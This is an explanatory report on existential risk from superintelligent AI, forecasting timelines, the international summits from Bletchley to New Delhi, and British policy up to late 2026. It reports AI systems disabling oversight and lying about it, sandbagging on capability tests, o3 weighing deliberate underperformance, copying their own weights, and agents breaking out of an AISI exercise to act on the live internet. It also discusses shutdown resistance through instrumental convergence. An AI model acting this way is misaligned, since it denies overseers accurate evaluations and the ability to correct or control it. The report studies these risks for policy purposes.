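# Governments, existential risk from superintelligent AI, and the dispute over how soon it could arrive

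## What do superintelligence, existential risk and timelines mean?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform the best human minds at almost all intellectual work. Some AI researchers, and the heads of several companies trying to build it, warn that such a system could escape human control and end human civilisation, perhaps within a few years. Other specialists think the danger is remote or the idea is confused. National governments have to decide how to respond to a warning that divides experts, and the decision is harder because people use the same words to mean different things.

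### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a widely quoted definition: a superintelligence is a mind, of whatever kind, that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom left open how it would work inside and whether it would have conscious experience, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as an aid to human thinking, quotes at length. The words "virtually all" matter. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does nothing else, so Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, exclude it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

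Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It roughly means AI that matches skilled humans across almost all intellectual work, but definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, set the bar at the median person. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Some people claim that AGI has already arrived, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes to the number of competing definitions.

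The predicted date can shift by years depending on which level of AI is meant. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or 2027, and AI smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031, NDTV (2026) reported. He did not use the terms AGI or superintelligence in that prediction. A journalist who labels the first milestone AGI and the second superintelligence would get dates about four years apart from the same answer. Speakers can also change which milestone they talk about. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly talks about superintelligence instead of AGI, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

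An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it didn't kill everyone. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, because the loss would not be permanent.

In most of the warnings, superintelligence leads to that outcome through loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer exercise control. The extinction argument mostly concerns the active form.

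Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing more capable successors, with decreasing human involvement. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in capability that would leave human intelligence far behind. The outcome depends on how strongly each gain speeds up the next. If capability C grows at a constant percentage rate (dC/dt = kC), growth is exponential. If the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to capability (dC/dt = kC²), growth is hyperbolic, and mathematically C becomes infinite at a finite date. Real systems run into shortages and bottlenecks long before that, so growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what point this slowdown would come for AI research.

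### Why superintelligence could be an existential risk

The argument has five steps.

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Those systems will pursue goals, since a system that can plan and act towards an objective is worth more to its owner than one that cannot.
3. The goals may differ from what the developers intended.
4. A system that greatly outmatches people may be able to prevent them from correcting it.
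5. A system pursuing the wrong goal, with nobody able to stop it, could kill everyone or permanently shut people out of decisions about their own future.

Mismatched goals have already appeared on a small scale. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was right, but the agent had learned to go to that spot rather than to get the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. In another case, the reward itself was wrong. Developers rewarded an agent for points in a racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

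Neither failure mattered, because people noticed and could change the program. The argument depends on that remedy failing. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system could resist shutdown without malice or a built-in wish to live. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligence whose only task is to make paper clips. It takes over the world's resources to make more of them and fights the people who try to switch it off. Some laboratory evidence supports the general pattern. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Such a blunt instruction invites the behaviour, so the result shows that models can act this way but is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

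The argument does not require an intelligence explosion and would still apply to a superintelligence that took fifty years to arrive. An explosion would increase the risk by leaving less time to find and fix a mistaken goal.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. The optimists' most common reason for dismissing existential risk, given by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. This is mainly an objection about timing, and someone can hold it while accepting that superintelligence would be dangerous if it arrived. Among the premises of the argument for existential risk, critics most often rejected the claim that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Eight speakers held that AI is a tool and the danger lies in human misuse, and five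 held that a designed machine lacks the drives that evolution gave people. Only four relied on human oversight and safeguards.

A survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning points slightly in the same direction (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the two-point gap means nothing by itself. Podcast guests are not a random sample either.

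The tool objection is weaker than it looks. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that AI systems have only the purposes people build into them, but still treats the risk as real because a badly specified task is enough to cause harm. The paper-clip machine, for example, does exactly what its makers told it to do. To rebut this argument, a critic has to show that a highly capable system would abandon its task when its operators object. Bengio and colleagues add that people would also have to deploy the system somewhere it had, or could gain, the access to do serious harm, which is partly a matter of choice.

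### Four questions that public debate runs together

The debate involves four questions: whether superintelligent AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how likely that is, how soon it could happen, and what governments should do now. People routinely answer one of these and let listeners infer the answers to the others.

People who agree that an existential catastrophe is possible can still differ widely on how likely it is. An analyst might give a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, a 30% chance that it has dangerous goals if built, and a 40% chance that correction then fails. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6%. If the three figures are 95%, 90% and 90%, the result is 77%. Real estimates are even further apart. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at effectively zero. Such estimates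 are called "P(doom)", and speakers often quote them without a date, which leaves the timing unclear.

These disputes are mostly about how the world works. Koçak and colleagues traced opposing arguments on existential risk to their root disagreements and found that about 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts and 11% values. Both sides generally want humanity to survive. But agreeing on the forecast would not necessarily settle the policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers with identical forecasts may still choose differently because they weigh harms and benefits differently and have different options.

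A minister who thinks the catastrophe possible, unlikely and distant might still favour regulation, on the grounds that laws and treaties take many years to negotiate and modest rules impose little burden. Defence planners reason the same way about attacks they do not expect. In July 2025, Brookings took a similar view of the risk and its timing but concluded that there was plenty of time and that policymakers should put most of their effort into more urgent harms.

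An official who thinks the catastrophe is likely and soon may still not support regulation. The official might believe that national rules would hold back the more careful developers and give the lead to a reckless rival, or that no legislature could write a workable law in time. Both beliefs may be wrong, but they are about what rules can achieve, so evidence about AI capabilities alone will not refute them.

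Timing affects policy through what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who advocates a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it to arrive while there is still time to act.

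### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is better understood as a set of probabilities spread over many years than as the single year newspapers often print. The invented forecast below is an example.

| Superintelligence arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 30% |
| 2040 to 2049 | 10% |
| 2050 to 2099 | 20% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% |

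The median is 2040, which means the forecaster sees a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before that year and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. The forecaster thinks it probably won't arrive before 2030 but gives a 20% chance that it will, slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with a die. An official who hears only "2040" and puts off all preparation until 2035 accepts at least a one-in-five risk of being too late. It would also be a mistake to report the 20% chance as an expert's prediction that superintelligence will arrive this decade.

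The 20% here is the tail, the part of the forecast far from the middle, and its size can't be worked out from the median. A second forecaster could share the median of 2040 and put only 2% before 2030. The two forecasts would look identical in a headline that gave only the median, but they differ tenfold on the probability before 2030, which matters most to a government planning for the next few years. Genewein and colleagues make a similar warning that, because growth compounds, modest uncertainty about its rate creates enormous uncertainty about dates. They estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. If the true rate were fivefold, a ten-year projection would be too high by a factor of about a thousand.

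A forecaster's median can also move later simply because time passes. Suppose 2030 comes and nobody has built a superintelligence. The 20% chance of its arriving by then is gone, so the new median falls halfway through the remaining 80%. Half of that is 40 points, and counting 40 points on from 2030 in the table leads to 2050. The median is now ten years later, although the forecaster has learned only that superintelligence has not arrived yet. The change doesn't prove bad faith. Nor is one missed 20% chance proof of bad judgement, though a long run of them would suggest it.

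None of these figures is the probability of catastrophe. If the same forecaster thought that superintelligence, once built, had a 10% chance of causing disaster, the chance of it arriving before 2030 and causing disaster would be 2%.

Forecasts also depend on what the forecaster was asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues think part of the 69-year gap arises because the second question concerns economic deployment as well as ability, but they also report that different wordings of the same target can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI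 by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The relevant date for loss of control is when the capability first exists, because a dangerous system could do harm before its developer had sold it to anyone.

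## How did extinction risk enter government policy, and why did attention then move elsewhere?

Worry about losing control of thinking machines is as old as computing, and Bengio and colleagues point out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced it. It became a concern for government ministers in 2023. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers' *Statement on AI Extinction* also lists the head of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta.

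The sentence was easy to sign because it left out how and when AI might kill everyone, and what to do about it. The organisers mainly wanted to make the subject respectable, and signatures from people building the technology probably helped more than any argument could have.

Five months later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister and an advocate of acting before the danger is near, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published.

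### What the Bletchley signatories agreed to believe

The signatories' main warning was about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They thought that what these models can do at their most powerful might lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or "unintentional". They also accepted that substantial risks may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system does what people want. In their view, these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which are therefore hard to predict.

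This is much weaker than the extinction statement. It does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", or give a probability or a date. It also discusses the control problem and catastrophe in separate sentences. Readers may connect them because of the word "unintentional", but a government worried only about engineered viruses and cyberattacks could have signed sincerely. Of the four questions that public debate conflates, the signatories answered only whether the harm is possible, and they answered it for catastrophe, which need not be existential.

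Their promises were modest too. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies, while recognising that "our approaches may differ". They also endorsed "pro-innovation" and proportionate regulation. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh still considers Bletchley unique because governments there took seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that AI companies might succeed in building AGI.

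China agreed only to the general declaration. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies discussed how to test new models. China was not a party to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, again without China.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

| Summit | Parties to the text | Passage on loss of control | Who stayed out |
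|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Unintended issues of control" | None of the countries represented |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Models may "evade human oversight" | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | None | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | Nigeria and Türkiye, alone among the Bletchley parties |

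The ministers in Seoul used the most specific language on loss of control. In a statement reprinted by the Australian Department of Industry in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks through a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. They listed this danger alongside help with chemical and biological weapons. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

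China's ministry attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Sixteen companies from China, the United States, Europe and the Middle East, however, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A UK government press release explained that, under these commitments, developers would consult governments when deciding at what point a risk becomes unmanageable.

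France then made the next meeting an "AI Action Summit". More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 100 participants at Bletchley. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the themes as investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment, and the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls speakers telling delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and researchers hurriedly booking hotel rooms around the city to discuss security threats and company safety plans.

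The final text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories agreed on a platform for public-interest AI, more work on the environment and a network of observatories to study jobs. CSIS's account of the concrete results includes no risk thresholds. When a draft leaked shortly before the summit, the campaigner Andrea Miotti complained in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) that it contained "absolutely nothing" on the security risks of superintelligent systems.

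China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson wanted more clarity on global governance and more on the "harder questions around national security", while the Americans reportedly disliked the passages on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported that the United States had also insisted on no mention of existential risk. If so, the United States refused to sign even though France had left the subject out.

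Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), telling delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He promised that American technology would remain the world's standard and free of ideological bias, and that AI would create jobs. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that restrictions would unfairly favour the companies already on top. His best-known line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", appears in the *Spectator*'s transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. These arguments were about the harm regulation could do, and Vance did not argue that people will always be able to control AI. The closest he came was a claim that it "will never replace human beings", which was about workers.

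Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI in both cases). The documents suggest that this was a narrower change, although it looked like part of the same retreat and CSIS cited it that way. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and added that the institute's work "won't change". The topics he ruled out were bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, and that the country should not ignore this. Loss of control therefore stayed in the institute's remit.

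By the New Delhi summit, the texts no longer contained anything Washington objected to. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, as did Russia, Iran and Cuba (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "risk" or "safety". The section on secure AI comes closest to the subject of the earlier summits. It acknowledges that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important and gives some support to "industry-led voluntary measures". The rest concerns access to computing power, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. This was the first of the summits held in the Global South, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the accompanying boost to investment at $200 billion. Nigeria and Türkiye are not on the published list of endorsers, which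 does not show whether they refused to sign or just had not done so.

### Why the subject dropped out

Ó hÉigeartaigh blames politics, saying that leaders in Paris wanted to show they would speed AI up and were adjusting to recent election results. A change of government does explain much of the shift in the United States, which signed the passages on control at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden but reportedly wanted the subject removed under President Trump.

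Changes of government do not explain how the turn away from extinction risk began. In May 2024, before Labour won power in Britain and almost six months before Trump's election, the leaders at Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". They had also begun to describe innovation and inclusivity as goals interrelated with safety. France and India changed the agenda as hosts without changing leaders, since Emmanuel Macron was president of France throughout and Narendra Modi led India at the time of both the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. In Britain, the new government kept loss of control on the institute's list.

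Competition for investment fits the timing better. Each host chose the themes of its own summit, and the hosts after Seoul were competing for data centres and capital. The French president was trying to attract €109 billion, which gave him a reason not to open with human extinction. Even the British announcement about the security institute had "growth" in its title and came with a deal with Anthropic. Governments had wanted AI investment before 2025, but by then the sums had become very large, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into American AI infrastructure alone.

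Vance used competition with China to argue for speed, promising that Americans would build the most powerful systems at home on American chips. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, just before the Paris summit made the race look closer. But competition is a weak explanation for the overall shift away from extinction risk. The rivalry was already intense in November 2023, when the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. China also signed the Paris summit's statement, and its experts called there for cooperation on reducing AI risk. Competition explains why Washington opposed limits on American companies much better than it explains why France and India chose the topics they did.

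The remaining possible explanation is doubt about the science. Some of the speakers in Paris plainly thought extinction far-fetched, but the evidence had not moved in their favour. Models had improved enormously since Bletchley, and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw scepticism weakening among experts who had earlier dismissed the companies' claims. The governments at New Delhi also gave no scientific reason for leaving out loss of control. Doubt probably made it easier to change the subject, rather than prompting the change, because a minister risks little politically by talking about something else when specialists disagree this much.

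The format made this worse. Thirty governments with advanced AI industries can agree on a pointed statement about models that evade oversight, but ninety governments, many of which mainly want access to the technology, will agree only on wording that none of them objects to. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in 2025 that trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, and that extreme risks needed smaller, more technical channels of their own.

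That partly happened, at least until the autumn of 2026, when the subject returned to high politics in Washington and Beijing. AISI went on testing models. CSIS found that many of the companies that had made commitments in Seoul kept them, although none presented its safety plan at the Paris summit. Twelve companies published or updated such plans during 2025. The scientific review launched at Bletchley also continued.

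### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a shared assessment of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. An interim version came out at the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides much of the secretariat.

A team of more than 30 independent writers drafted the 2026 edition from evidence published before December 2025. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to reviewers from industry and civil society, a group of senior advisers, and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The advisers ranged from Hinton to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting claims that superintelligence is imminent. The nominating countries included China but not the United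 States. The panel could comment on technical matters, but the writers decided what to do with the comments.

Bengio and colleagues focus on severe cases of loss of control, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Such a case requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. They judge that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in the relevant ones.

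The laboratory evidence is patchy. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its working notes that a task might be a test, and considered doing badly on purpose. This matters because safety testing depends on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. However, models could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers, such as passing an identity check to rent server space. In one experiment a model did copy what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server, but the researchers had given it the opportunity.

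One reassuring part of the assessment quickly became dated. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long because they lost track of long tasks, but noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It found that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Completing long tasks in a test is still some way from evading determined opponents in the real world, so this weakens one barrier without removing the others.

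The contributing experts disagreed about how likely loss of control is, and the writers gave no probability. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the abilities it would need, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They conclude that there is too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would develop into actual loss of control. They give no direct advice, but say that managing the risk could require "substantial advance preparation".

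Nothing in the AI report binds a government. The report makes no policy recommendations, its panel endorses no regulatory approach, and a disclaimer states that the contents need not represent the views of any government that supported the work. Because the writers work independently, governments are not committed to what they write. By contrast, governments approve the summaries for policymakers from the United Nations' climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes the result harder for them to disown. Officials had no such vote on the AI report, so they could welcome it and then ignore it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of its forewords, in which he praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act when a model crosses them. Neither appeared in the declaration that his government brought to the summit that month.

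## How has the British government's view changed?

In October 2025, British officials described loss of control over AI as a possible future threat that they ought to study. By the end of November 2026, the prime minister was telling MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways nobody could guarantee to control. Over those thirteen months, the government's language changed far more than its demands on AI companies.

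The October warning came from Sir Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The Independent reported that McCallum wanted to examine future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control", and that British spies had begun the work. He said it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, but he also mentioned the risk of hype and denied "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". In its description of the speech, the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper house, explained that experts had identified theoretical ways humans could lose control of AI, but that nobody knew how likely or how damaging this would be.

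MI5 plans for many threats that never materialise, so the speech is poor evidence of how likely the service thought losing control of AI was. But it brought the subject, previously discussed mostly by AI specialists, into MI5's annual account of threats to the country.

Ministers were vaguer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer of 5 March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, said that the government was preparing for emerging risks, including "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". Rapid progress is a different worry from loss of control, since an official could expect rapid progress and still trust engineers to keep the systems under control.

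### The incidents of summer 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and brought Narayan into cabinet meetings as minister for AI. The same month, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) began causing problems that ministers had to explain.

On 28 July, the security team at the government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of AI models' hacking skills. Staff had run the same exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent had left the exercise and taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The investigators counted 19 such actions. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

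Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She reminded Narayan that several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July, and asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient.

Three days later, Narayan gave Parliament a general account of the summer in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026, HCWS314). In each case, according to the statement, operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its surroundings, and left it alone for hours or days. The agent chose its own method and took consequential actions that the operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such cases. Narayan began with the economic and medical benefits of AI, but then argued that "our ability to understand,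 secure, and control these systems must advance with them".

These incidents bear on part of the argument about superintelligence. Under the conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for severe loss of control, the agents had the opportunity, because somebody had left a route to the internet open, and they showed a tendency to go beyond their instructions in roughly one run in twelve. They did not show that they could resist correction, and AISI's staff stopped the agents as soon as they noticed. It is less comforting that this happened to an organisation whose job is to test dangerous models, and that its staff found out from the data traffic.

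The government did not respond with new rules. In early August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Britain had not ruled out legally requiring tests of frontier models before release, although Narayan defended the voluntary system. In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In it, he also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before.

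MPs questioned Burnham about the risk from AI in the Commons that month, after a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. He acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. MPs also asked about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If the report was right, the institute had no access to a model it existed to test, and no legal power to demand it.

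### AISI's letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out their concerns in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published the next day. They note that AI companies already use AI to develop new models, and argue that as AI systems take over more of this work, progress could speed up while people become less able to monitor it. Since nobody has a dependable way to make models behave as intended, they argue, this could produce systems that people cannot control.

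*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the letter's two main figures, which come from the companies and are the evidence for the starting point. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

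Anthropic's figure is more informative because it concerns who directs the work. OpenAI's compares the value of the agents' usage with a wage bill, and a company can use a lot of computing on agents that discover little. The wage bill also leaves out shares, which can make up much of a researcher's pay there. Neither figure amounts to recursive self-improvement without people, since people still led about three quarters of the work at Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is striking because it changed so quickly, but the trend can't be projected forward in a straight line, because the tasks AI took over first may have been the easiest to hand over. De Zoete and Burnikell judged only that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

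The AI Security Institute (AISI) covered cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and autonomy in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public survey of what leading models can do. The autonomy tests included simplified versions of AI research and of a model copying itself across computers. For cybersecurity, AISI estimates how long a task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* highlighted the finding that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

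That estimate soon looked too slow. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains. The calculation used tasks that models completed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% METR uses, and capped the amount of text a model could process in each attempt. The difference between the two rates compounds quickly:

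- Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year and by 8 in two years.
- Doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9 in a year and by more than 34 in two years.

The directors added in the letter that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). A sixfold increase in task length means that an agent can do much more work before anyone checks on it, and the summer's incidents all involved agents that people had left alone. The increase does not, however, make a model six times as dangerous.

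According to Faisal, the directors wrote that no known method makes a model reliably behave as its developers want. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reproduces a passage in which they also found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The directors claimed only that there was no evidence the methods would work, which is different from having evidence that they would fail. Whether that should alarm a government depends on who bears the burden of proof. Aviation regulators require a manufacturer to demonstrate that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and by that standard the letter would be a reason not to proceed. Most software reaches the public without any such proof, and if AI is treated the same way, the letter is a reason for more research.

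De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them on the current course. They warned of "potentially significant consequences for harm", a phrase that covers extinction but also much lesser harms. They still went further than Bengio and colleagues, who in February had thought the evidence too thin to judge.

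### Burnham's tipping point

On 30 November, Burnham read the directors' conclusion aloud, including the words "highly uncertain", to the Liaison Committee, the panel of MPs that questions the prime minister. His own statement that afternoon, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), was less qualified. He described a world "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

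In the hearing, he used "tipping point" more loosely. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world was already "at the tipping point", where AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". He therefore placed the tipping point sometimes in the future and sometimes in the present, and the term could refer to self-improving AI or to harm in general. Listeners had a particular harm in mind, because a cyberattack the previous week had led officials to take the Department for Work and Pensions' welfare and pension services offline.

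The attack is weak evidence for the warning about control. Burnham told the committee that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, but later in the same answer said the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street kept to the more cautious wording. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself. If people used AI to attack a ministry, they misused a tool that was under their control, which is the opposite of AI escaping control. AI-assisted attacks did surge, and Burnham said there were more in November than in the previous six months combined.

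He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

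Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its leaders meet in Manchester that November. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and to offer its expertise to other countries.

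In Collins and Elmore's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written exchange completed on 27 November, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the MP Victoria Collins that AI would be at the heart of the presidency, but that details would have to wait until after Miami. He said the purpose of addressing the most critical risks was "to drive adoption and enable growth". Only three days later, Burnham published the guardrails and put human control first. AISI's letter probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Burnham had already promised international action on frontier AI at the United Nations, and he telephoned or met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated.

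### How much of this binds anyone?

| Measure | Who would have to act | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | None; a proposal for 2027 |
| AISI's international standards | Governments and developers that adopt them | None; a text for discussion |
| AISI's tests of frontier models | Companies that accept the offer | Voluntary |
| AI cabinet committee | British ministers | None over companies |
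| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Binding once in force, with fines |

The only new legal duties are in the cyber bill, and they apply to the organisations that hackers attack. Health, energy and water services would face tougher security rules and have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill also treats data centres as infrastructure that needs protection, but as Burnham describes it, it would not stop a developer from training a self-improving model in one. Government services might remain outside the new rules, since ministers have promised only to review whether to include them.

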